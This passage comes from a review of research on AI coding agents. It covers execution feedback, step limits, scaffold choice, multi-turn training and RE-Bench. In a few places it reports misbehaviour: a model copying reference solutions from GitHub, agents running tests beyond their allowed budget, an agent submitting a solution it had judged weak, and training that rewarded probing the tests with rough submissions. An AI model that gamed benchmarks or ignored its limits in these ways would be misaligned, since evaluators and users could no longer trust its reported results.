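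OpenCode's model usually failed earlier. Only 11% of its checked failures included a passing test. It did best with a budget of one test run, although it exceeded that budget too, running tests 11 to 13 times per task. With no limit, it often submitted no patch. Lin and colleagues think this was because test output filled its 65,000-token context window.

The experiment found no evidence that execution helps more on harder repairs. On the 13 Verified tasks whose reference patch changes at least four separate blocks of code, Claude Code resolved six without execution and three with it, while Codex resolved eight either way. These are far too few tasks to show that execution hurts on complex bugs.

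### Limits of the experiment

Agents that could not run the project could still search the code, open files, reconsider and edit over many steps, and they had a basic Python interpreter for simple commands. The 98% is therefore the share of performance that agents keep when they work in a loop without execution. It does not directly measure performance on bounded answers, but it helps explain the pipeline results. In Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2, the four best agents lost between a fifth and a third of their loop scores when they could write only one untested patch in a fixed pipeline. Lin and colleagues' commercial agents also worked without tests, but they kept the loop and lost almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the models and task samples differ, but it suggests that on SWE-bench the loop's advantage comes more from searching and editing freely than from running code.

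The result may not hold for newer or less familiar code. Both benchmarks are old, and agents resolved 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). Lin and colleagues offer two arguments that memorisation doesn't explain why execution mattered so little. The first is that an agent's patches with and without execution were identical on only 24% of tasks for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, but a model can remember the idea of a repair and write it differently each time. The second is that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared, but the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were selected from the 2023 benchmark, whose repairs were already public.

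The open-weight model adds little evidence about whether running code helps, because it could rarely repair these bugs at all. It resolved 10% of the 200 tasks both with and without execution, and it failed 172 of them in both conditions.

The experiment also covers only bug repair. Lin and colleagues note that agents may need to run code to speed up a program, which requires measuring its speed, or to find some security flaws. In machine-learning experiments, the main reason to run code is usually to measure the score.

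### Trading strategies: ten attempts with the grader's feedback

On some tasks, the first answer is much worse than a later one. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) gave models 400 descriptions of trading strategies to turn into programs for Backtrader, a Python library that simulates trading on historical prices. Each program must pass four checks in order: it must compile, run on the price data without crashing, make at least one trade, and follow the description, as judged by a language model.

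A model's first attempt is a bounded answer. After a failure, the model receives the type of error and the system's message and can try again, for up to ten attempts in total. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by a given attempt for four of the 17 models.

| Model | First attempt | By the third | By the tenth | First attempt as a share of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 95.2% | 97.5% | 78% |
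| GPT-5.4 | 70.2% | 91.5% | 95.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.2% | 74.0% | 87.2% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.5% | 30.9% | 47.6% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost 22 points, nearly all of them by the third attempt. Compilation errors were rare across all the models. Many failures came from peculiarities of Backtrader. An indicator in this library is an object that holds a series of values, so the code needs `[0]` after the indicator's name to get the current value. Models often left out the `[0]`, and the program crashed. This mistake is easy to fix once an error message points to it.

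The feedback also comes from the same four checks that decide the score, so it reveals much more than feedback on SWE-bench, where agents never see the hidden tests. A model is told if its program made no trades or the judge rejected it, and it stops as soon as the program passes. In ordinary work, a user can easily check whether a program crashes or trades, but seldom has a judge to check whether it matches the request. Ten attempts also give an unreliable judge ten chances to accept a wrong program. Khoroshilov and colleagues did not run a control with ten independent attempts and no feedback, so part of the gain may come from trying again rather than from the error messages.

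Feedback was much better at fixing crashes than misunderstandings. Averaged over the models, the share of tasks that ended in a crash fell from 26.8% after one attempt to 7.9% at the end, and the share with no trades fell from 17.8% to 4.7%. The share that the judge rejected rose from 2.7% to 5.6%, mainly because more programs reached the judge. The judge rejected about 5% of the programs that reached it on the first attempt and 6% at the end.

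The model doesn't choose its actions in the repeated setting, which Khoroshilov and colleagues call agentic. A program runs the code after every attempt and returns the result, as a fixed pipeline with a repair call could do. The 22-point gain therefore required feedback and further attempts, but not an agent that decides what to do next.

### Radiation simulations: a manual and a simulator

*PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on input files for PHITS, a program that simulates how radiation passes through matter. PHITS has its own input language, and little of its documentation is on the public web. In the hardest part of the benchmark, the model writes a complete file from a description of the physical problem. The scorer runs the file and compares the results with those of a reference file.

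| Help available to GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, of 86 |
|---|---|
| Task description only | 0 |
| PHITS manual | 28 |
| Manual and a catalogue of the language's rules | 49 |
| Manual and catalogue, with more reasoning | 52 |
| Manual, catalogue and the researchers' own agent system | 57 |
| Manual, catalogue and Codex | 63 |

The first four rows are bounded answers. Both agent systems could run PHITS, read its messages and revise the file, and their success rates were 9 to 16 percentage points higher than that of the single answer with 49 successes. The agents could learn less about the grading than in *QuantCode-Bench*, because they could see whether their simulation ran and what it produced, but not the reference results. A PHITS user could get the same feedback.

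The agents also used more reasoning than the single answers, which ran on a medium setting. Codex used the model's "xhigh" setting, as did the researchers' own system for repairs. With more reasoning, single answers solved 52 tasks, which cuts the agents' advantage to between 6 and 13 points and brings the single-answer score to 83% of Codex's. Ji and Boriskina ran each setup only once, so the five-task difference between single answers and their own system could be due to chance.

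Documentation made a much larger difference than execution, raising the score from 0 to 49 tasks without any loop. The loop could help even less when the prompt already contained a working file, because GPT-5.4 made the requested change correctly in 62 of 65 such files with a single answer, even without the manual. In another 131 tasks, the prompt contained a broken file and the error message from PHITS. The model repaired 70% of these files in one response without the manual and 89% with the manual and catalogue. So a bounded answer can benefit from execution if someone runs the code beforehand and puts the output in the prompt.

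Most of the remaining errors produced no error message. Of the 29 tasks that the researchers' system failed, 25 ended with a file that ran. In one case, the description specified particles per unit of area and energy, but the file used a setting that left out the energy, so the simulation ran normally but measured the wrong quantity. Repair also did harm on four of the 29 tasks, where the single answer had been correct but the agent system changed working parts of its file while trying to fix something else.

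### Is unfamiliarity the explanation?

Models' training data includes a great deal of Python and code from the popular projects in SWE-bench, but much less Backtrader code and hardly any PHITS. Feedback might therefore help most when the training data covers little about a format or how a library behaves. Researchers can test this idea by setting similar exercises in common and rare programming languages.

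In Li and Krishnamachari's *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 90% of short exercises in Python, 74% in Erlang and 39% in Idris, a rare language with very strict rules about types of data. With up to 20 rounds of feedback from the compiler and failed tests, it solved 54 of the 56 Idris exercises, or 96%. Access to the Idris manual without this feedback raised the score only to 61%, whereas for PHITS documentation was nearly a full substitute for feedback. On difficult exercises, GPT-5 used most of the rounds to get the program to compile and needed few repairs after that.

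*Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar jump in ABAP, a language for SAP's business software that has little public code. Most of the 180 tasks are adaptations of short Python exercises. GPT-5 solved 19.3% at the first attempt and 77.1% after five rounds of feedback. About 85% of its failed attempts had syntax errors. The feedback included results from the tests that decided success, so the 77.1% score, like those in *QuantCode-Bench*, benefits from information about the grading.

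These results fit the explanation, but *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) shows its limits. The benchmark sets 80 problems in five deliberately strange programming languages. Befunge-98, for instance, arranges a program on a two-dimensional grid, and Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The table compares GPT-5.4's results in three of the five languages with GPT-5's in Idris and ABAP.

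| Language and model | First answer | After feedback | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idris, GPT-5 | 39% | 96% | 20 |
| ABAP, GPT-5 | 19.3% | 77.1% | 5 |
| Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 5 |
| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 5 |
| Whitespace, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 5 |

Feedback may explain little of even the small gain in Befunge-98. When GPT-5.4 wrote eight independent answers to each problem without feedback, at least one was correct for 8.8% of the problems, only two problems fewer than with feedback. In Whitespace, GPT-5.4 almost never produced a program that the interpreter could read, although the prompt contained the language's full documentation.

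Idris and Brainfuck each have roughly 2,000 projects on GitHub by the respective researchers' counts, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Idris resembles other functional languages that models know well, while Brainfuck has only eight commands, from which the programmer must build everything else. A model probably needs to know enough about a language to use an error message to improve its program.

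Whether a model can repair its code also depends on the kind of error. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which tests small models, reports high repair rates for syntax errors and undefined names, where the message identifies the mistake, and low rates when a test reports only a wrong result, such as 3 instead of 5. *PROBE* (2026) finds that compiler feedback raises success by an average of five percentage points. The gain is largest in Rust, whose compiler gives detailed messages and where models had made the most compilation errors.

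Feedback from running code therefore helps most when the code is unfamiliar, the mistake produces an informative message, and the model knows enough to act on it. Running code helps little on SWE-bench because strong models rarely make simple errors in ordinary Python, and their remaining mistakes often pass the tests the models write. It may help more in an unusual private codebase. Banning execution again, this time on the disguised codebases from *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, would show whether familiarity with the original projects hid some of the value of running code.

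### What passing the tests leaves out

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter the project. In March 2026, METR published a study of this gap, for which it recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told who or what had written each patch. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

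The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 points lower than their scores from the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

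Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not properly fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This could overstate the gap, because OpenAI found that many of the benchmark's tests reject working solutions. But when the maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks, they found a valid patch for only one.

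The agents had no chance to respond to the reviews, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompts could remove many of the problems. A maintainer's comments can also point out faults that no test covers, such as a needlessly complicated repair, so an experiment that measures only test results can't detect the benefit of revising in response to them.

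The gap also makes retained shares harder to interpret. METR reviewed only patches by agents, so it is unclear whether maintainers would reject single-answer patches more or less often. If an agent stops revising a patch once the tests pass, the loop may raise its benchmark score without making the patch more acceptable to maintainers. But if the agent uses the extra steps to learn how the rest of the project is written, the tests may understate what the loop adds.

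## Number of steps, choice of scaffold and training for multi-step work

More steps let an agent search, test and revise more, but they also cost money and give it more chances to make mistakes. On SWE-bench tasks, agents get most of the benefit well before they stop on their own.

### Limits on the number of steps

*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the loop of that name, reported that GPT-4 took a median of 12 steps on the SWE-bench tasks it solved. By late 2025, the medians for five leading agents on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 41 to 58 steps. To find out how many steps agents need, Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, ran three models in the open-source TRAE Agent loop on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each model without a step limit, then limited it in turn to the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of the step counts from its unlimited runs. After every step,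 the scaffold showed the agent how many steps remained.

| Model | No limit | 75th-percentile limit | 50th-percentile limit | 25th-percentile limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 71% (64 steps) | 63% (52 steps) | 60% (44 steps) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 65% (about 44 steps) | 52% (about 28 steps) | 26% (19 steps) |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 57% (about 66 steps) | 57% (about 49 steps) | 49% (about 39 steps) |

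The loosest limit cut costs by 24% for Claude, 38% for GPT-4.1 and 68% for Gemini. The change in the number of solved tasks ranged from −5 to +2, which could be chance. Late steps are the most expensive because the model has the most history to reread. Gemini's input price also doubles when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, so ending its longest runs saved even more.

Under the tightest limit, Claude and GPT-4.1 kept about 80% of the scores they got with no limit, but Gemini kept 41% and submitted no patch on 63 tasks.

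With reminders of the 44-step limit, Claude solved 60 tasks. Without a limit, it solved 75, but only 24 of them within 44 steps. The length of an unlimited run is therefore a poor guide to how many steps the task requires. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports a similar problem in mini-SWE-agent, where agents without a running count of commands tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

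The effect of a limit also depends on how evaluators grade unfinished work. Gao and Peng's figure of 24 counts every run that goes over the limit as having no patch. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) instead graded whatever patch existed when time ran out. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached their 50-minute limit on 78 tasks, and its patch was already correct on 65 of them.

Some step limits cut off useful work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) first gave Kimi K3 at most 60 steps on SWE-bench Verified tasks. It then reran the 112 runs that had reached this limit, allowing 120 steps, and 108 finished. The 60-step limit had mainly stopped runs with sparse task descriptions, where the agent took more steps.

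A flexible limit avoids some of this loss. Gao and Peng also tried starting with a low limit and granting extra steps only to agents that had not finished. This gave nearly the same scores as offering the higher limit from the start and cost 6% to 24% less. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues used records of earlier repairs to decide when an agent should stop. This cut costs by 19% to 55% and lost at most 0.2% of resolved tasks.

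Gao and Peng's lowest limit was 19 steps, so these results are weak evidence about how an agent performs with only one or two. They do show that an agent may need only 40 steps to reach a benchmark score obtained in runs of 60, provided it can plan for the limit.

### Long runs and failed runs

Success also levels off when agents choose how long to work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in OpenHands four times on each SWE-bench Verified task and ranked the four runs by cost. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then stayed about the same. The most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. In expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

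Because these are runs of the same model on the same task, task difficulty can't explain the pattern. But an agent that misreads the problem early often works longer, so the extra steps may be a result of failure more than a cause of it. Dan and colleagues found the same association: the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many written tokens as the median successful one. *BeyondSWE* (2026), which covers tasks beyond bug fixing in a single codebase, reports that success rises with token use at first and then flattens or declines.

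Agents are also bad at recognising when to give up. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested failed the same 100 tasks. Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens on each of these than on the tasks that every model solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was less than half a million. A limit on steps saves the most money with models like Kimi K2, and it doesn't reduce their success on tasks they would fail anyway.

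### Differences between agent loops

*EET* reports that GPT-5-mini resolved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in Agentless, a fixed pipeline, 55.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop, and 66.2% in TRAE Agent, a more elaborate loop. Moving from the pipeline to the simple loop added 22 points and raised the cost of running the whole benchmark from $14 to $16. Moving to TRAE Agent added another 11 points but raised the cost to $162. TRAE Agent made about 117 model calls per task, eight times as many as mini-SWE-agent.

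The best-known commercial scaffolds don't clearly outperform simple ones. In February 2026, METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic agent loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Before every action in Triframe, one model call gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and more calls rate the proposals, so that only the highest-rated action runs.

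METR estimated a 50% time horizon for each combination, then repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, although Triframe, METR's own scaffold, tended to do better than Codex. METR also found that giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its horizon.

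Anthropic and OpenAI designed their scaffolds mainly for work alongside a person, which may have been a disadvantage in these fully automated tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as weak when it reached the last item of its plan, but still submitted it.

The differences are also mostly small in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. For this benchmark, engineers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, leaving 642. Dan and colleagues then ran three open-weight models in three loops, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Only Pi and OpenCode have special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

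| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 points |

Scores this close to 100 leave little room for a better loop to raise them. Inkling's failure rate was nearly twice as high in Pi (15.9%) as in OpenCode (8.4%). On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of these tasks in every loop, so its high overall score doesn't fully explain why its results were so stable.

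The choice of loop affected token use more than success rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two other models in three loops on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the loop changed a model's success rate by at most 8 points, but its tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

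Internet access can distort such comparisons more than the loop does. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They therefore cut off internet access for the runs in the table, because copied solutions would have inflated the loop's advantage over a bounded answer.

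### An exception: CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark developers' own scaffold, and 78% in Claude Code. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after the developers corrected grading errors. Sonnet 4.5 also did better in Claude Code, scoring 62% compared with 44% in CORE-Agent, but the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

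Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later tested newer models as well on a corrected version with 39 tasks.

| Model | CORE-Agent | The developer's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |

The reasoning settings also differ between some of these runs. On the newer benchmark, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank to three tasks for Opus 4.5, so the original near-doubling was partly due to the old benchmark. But GPT-5.4 had a 44-point gap, and Opus 4.6 solved every task in the scaffold where GPT-5.4 did worst. CORE-Agent therefore suits some models poorly but isn't a bad scaffold in general.

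The run records suggest a reason. GPT-5.4 read answers from an image of a figure in 56% of its runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Across the models, reading a figure usually worked after the paper's code had run properly, but agents that gave up on the code and fell back on a figure were right only about half the time. Agents in CORE-Agent also rewrote a paper's code from scratch more often. Rewrites succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 95% for targeted fixes to the original code.

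Even on CORE-Bench, removing the loop would probably lower scores more than choosing the wrong one. The questions ask for results that a paper's code produces, and a model that can't run the code has no reliable way to find them. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in an unsuitable loop, which is probably far above what it could achieve with bounded answers. Still, an evaluator who tested GPT-5.4 only with CORE-Agent would have greatly underestimated how much the loop adds.

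### Pass@(K,T): more attempts or more steps

A model's training can matter as much as the choice of loop. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), training on software tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. That 42-point gain is nearly as large as GPT-5.4's gap on CORE-Bench. Some of the gain may come from better programming rather than better use of the loop, and we can't tell how much from one score.

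Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore introduced Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of K independent runs succeeds when each run may take at most T steps. Researchers estimate it with the same formula as pass@k, using runs each limited to T steps. When T is 0, the model can't use any tools, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k.

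More attempts can't always replace more steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to look up the director's name and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't do the second search no matter how many attempts it gets, although it could still succeed if it already knew the director or guessed the answer.

Zhai and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 questions of this kind, with 64 runs per question and up to five searches per run. Without further training, the model answered 77 questions correctly at least once. That rose to 81 after reinforcement learning but fell to 73 after training to imitate expert runs on the same training problems. The gain of four questions from reinforcement learning could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of training is less likely to be, because the reinforcement-learning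 version solved nine questions that the imitation version never solved and missed only one that the imitation version did solve.

### What training for long runs improves

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same measure and varied the number of steps more systematically. They trained and tested small models on four kinds of task. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a complete program at each step and sees the unit test results. In BFCL, it calls software tools, and in InterCode-SQL, it queries databases.

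The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. A task counts as solved if any of eight runs succeeded. The standard training always allowed the full number of steps. BudgetMix, the researchers' alternative, varied the step limit from task to task during training and stated it in the prompt.

| Benchmark and maximum steps | Steps allowed in the test | Before training | Standard training | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
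| FrozenLake, 70 | 25% | 34.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| FrozenLake, 70 | 100% | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 25% | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 100% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| BFCL, 24 | 25% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| BFCL, 24 | 100% | 37.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 | 25% | 29.8% | 27.0% | 33.1% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 | 100% | 40.8% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

Standard training improved every score when all the steps were available, but lowered every score when only a quarter of them were. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks can't be completed in so few steps, though any DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL task can be solved with a single correct submission. The impossible tasks can't explain why scores fell after training, because the untrained model faced the same limit.

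To see what the training had changed, the researchers put the original and trained versions of the smaller Qwen3-4B in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose better in only 47% of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 43% in FrozenLake. When the researchers introduced errors by damaging the program or moving the agent away from its goal, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. The trained version also solved 38.5% of the damaged programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original.

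The training had thus mainly improved recovery from errors and performance late in a run. Recovery takes steps, so it loses most of its value under a tight step limit. During standard training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for complete runs rose while the average quality of individual submissions fell, probably because the reward depended only on eventual success. A model allowed ten attempts loses little reward by submitting a rough program to see which tests fail.

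Training affects any comparison between a loop and a bounded answer. On DeepCoder-MT, Qwen3-8B's score with a quarter of the steps was 75% of its full score before training and 47% after standard training. After training with BudgetMix, it was 68%, and the full score was as high as after standard training. Standard training therefore made the task look more dependent on many steps than it had to be, because the same model could have learned to do well under both step limits.

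A frontier model trained mostly in loops may be at a similar disadvantage when it has to answer once. This may partly explain why the performance of the strongest agents in Moonshot AI's comparison dropped so much when they wrote a single untested patch in a pipeline. Training them for that pipeline, as Kimi-Dev was trained, might have reduced the drop. We can't tell by how much from Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because its models are small, its tightest limit on DeepCoder-MT still allowed two or three submissions, and frontier models have probably had more practice with single answers than a model trained on one kind of loop.

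### When more steps do harm

In theory, extra steps should never hurt performance. Zhai and colleagues prove that Pass@(K,T) can't fall as the step limit T rises, because a run that has already succeeded doesn't use the additional steps. Gwern similarly argues that the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. Both arguments assume that an agent stops when it should. The proof also assumes that the agent behaves the same way under either limit, but Gao and Peng's agents changed their behavior when the limit changed.

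Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy after 82 steps with no step limit, but fixed it in 35 steps when it had one. In the failed run, it misread the error message when it reproduced the bug, then spent dozens of steps rewriting the wrong code and repairing errors that its own edits had caused. The limit may have kept the model focused in the second run, but two runs can also differ by chance.

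Researchers who compared 16,758 recorded runs with the reference patches use the term "Coherence Collapse" for one version of this failure, in which an agent reaches the right code, then overwrites its work or keeps changing it back and forth. Capable models in SWE-agent and OpenHands had edited the correct functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs, and coherence collapse was the largest group among these failures. In five runs, the agent wrote the exact reference patch and later destroyed it, and saving that version would have made all five succeed.

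Five runs are very few, but counting only exact matches greatly understates the problem, because a correct patch usually differs from the reference in some detail. An agent working on a real task has no reference patch to help it choose which version to save. A method that instead looked for agreement between runs raised GPT-5's score by three points, which could be chance.

Later steps still help more often than they hurt. When Kimi-Dev ran as an agent, for example, it had more correct patches at the end than after the first repair. A selector that compared early and late versions of each patch might keep the gains and avoid some of the losses.

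### Several requests in a row

Agents also become less reliable when a user keeps adding requests to the same project. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 26 programming tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. In every round, a simulated user adds or changes a requirement, and the tests check the new requirement and all earlier ones that still apply. An agent that fails a round gets no credit for that round or any later one. By the fifth round, the pass rate across agents was less than half its first-round level.

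The researchers also tested each round separately, starting from a correct reference version of the earlier work. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of these single rounds. When it had to build on its own code, it earned 54.0% of the possible credit, even though it received credit for a round if any of four attempts passed.

Much of this gap could come from the scoring rule. Suppose an agent has a 76.7% chance of passing each round of a nine-round task, whether it starts from its own code or the reference code. Because the first failure ends the task, one attempt would earn only 33% of the credit on average. The best of four independent attempts would average 69%, but if all four always failed at the same point, the average would still be 33%. The observed 54.0% lies between the two, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the agent's own code held it back. Shen and colleagues' analysis of the failures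 is more direct evidence, since it found that the stronger agents often broke earlier features or lost track of changed requirements.

A single round can include many model calls, so its score is not the score of a bounded answer. Opus 4.7 made nearly 70 calls per round, or about 590 per complete task. In such papers, "single-turn" often means one message from the user, followed by as many agent steps as the work requires. But Gao and Peng use "turn" for a single agent step, and in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) a "step" is an entire request with its own time limit. A drop from "single-turn" to "multi-turn" performance may therefore be the difference between one long agent run and several, which would not show how an agent without a loop performs.

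## Machine learning research by repeated experiment

Machine-learning research is less predictable than fixing a bug, where the report usually describes what the repaired program should do and a careful programmer can often tell from the code whether a patch will do it. An engineer who wants a model to make fewer errors can think of a dozen promising changes, but has to train the model again to find out which ones help. The engineer can then use each result to decide what to try next. The work has no natural end, because a better score is nearly always possible.

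### Five experiments on one task

In one competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, entrants write a program that predicts how many bicycles people will rent each hour. The training data covers the first 19 days of each month over two years, and the program must predict rentals on the remaining days from the date, the weather and similar facts. The error measure compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual numbers, so predicting 20 rentals when there were 10 adds about as much error as predicting 200 when there were 100.

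An agent can't see the correct answers for the test days, so it sets aside days 16 to 19 of each month as a validation set, trains on the earlier days and measures the error on that set. A run might begin as follows (the error values are invented, and lower is better).

| Experiment | Change | Validation error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train a random forest (many decision trees) on every column | Crash | Debug |
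| 2 | Leave out two columns that the test data lacks | 0.49 | Keep |
| 3 | Predict the logarithm of the rentals | 0.43 | Keep |
| 4 | Replace the forest with a neural network | 0.47 | Undo |
| 5 | Treat each hour differently on working days and days off | 0.40 | Keep |

The first program crashes because the training file has separate counts of registered and casual users, and the test file has neither. A model that reasoned carefully before giving a bounded answer could have avoided this crash. It could also have had the program predict logarithms from the start, because the error measure uses them. But it could only have guessed whether a forest or a neural network would do better on this data. The idea for the fifth experiment comes from the third, whose largest errors are at rush hour on public holidays.

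*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that automates this cycle. AIDE first prompts the model for several complete programs. A fixed rule then determines each step. If a program has crashed and still has repair attempts left, the model gets the error message and debugs the program. Otherwise, the model makes one change to the best working program, so that any difference in the score is due to that change. AIDE stores all programs and scores in a tree, gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts, and submits the program with the best validation score. With GPT-4 Turbo, it ranked 262nd out of 3,243 teams in the bicycle competition.

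In AIDE, the model writes the code but never chooses which program to work on or when to stop. This makes AIDE closer to a fixed pipeline with repair calls than to an agent loop, although results do affect the order of the calls. *MLE-World* (2026) calls AIDE the reference scaffold for MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions, and says most later agents for that benchmark are built on it.

### RE-Bench

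RE-Bench tests AI systems on AI research problems that they work on by repeated experiment. Its seven environments include speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor), optimising LLM Foundry (a codebase for training language models), and fine-tuning the old model GPT-2 to answer questions. In a fourth, the system builds an agent that solves programming-contest problems in Rust. In a fifth, a small scaling-law experiment, the system uses small training runs to choose the settings for a larger one.

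METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, a report from February 2025, found that 61 human experts averaged 0.64 on these problems over 71 eight-hour attempts, where the reference solution scores 1. METR had asked them to get a good score within two hours and the best score they could by the end of the eight, which may have lowered their scores somewhat at both points.

According to the report, METR designed its tasks so that they "cannot be answered in 'one-shot'" and require a system to use the command line and improve its solutions repeatedly. RE-Bench measures how well agents perform in a loop, but not how much worse they would do without one, because METR did not score single answers for comparison.

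METR needs a pass mark to estimate time horizons from these tasks, and its DeepSeek-V3 report counts a score of at least 0.8 as success. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* dataset collects pass-or-fail results for 37 models from METR's later run records. The dataset doesn't list the pass mark for each environment, so 0.8 may not apply to all of them.

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% |
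| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.0% |
| o3 | 19.3% |
| o1 | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |

Opus 4.6 has almost reached the top of this scale, so the success rate can no longer distinguish the strongest models. A pass mark can also exaggerate progress. If a model's scores are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, half of its runs pass a mark of 0.8. If every score then rises by 0.1, all of the runs pass. The 35-point jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may therefore reflect a smaller improvement in the solutions.

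When METR ran OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE in 2024, the model's average score on the seven problems passed the experts' within six hours, though the experts later caught up. On the kernel problem, its solution ran faster than any that nine experts produced in a total of 64 hours. Yet the same model passes in only about 1% of runs in the Stanford data. This may be partly because the scaffolds and budgets differ. A system can also beat the average expert and still fail, because the experts' average is well below the passing score of 0.8 even after eight hours.

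Newer benchmarks offer more tasks of this type. *AutoLab* (2026) has 36 long optimisation problems, and *Frontier-Eng* (2026) has 47 from several branches of engineering. Both measure how good a solution an agent finds within a budget, so they share RE-Bench's limitation in measuring what the loop adds.

### One answer against repeated improvement

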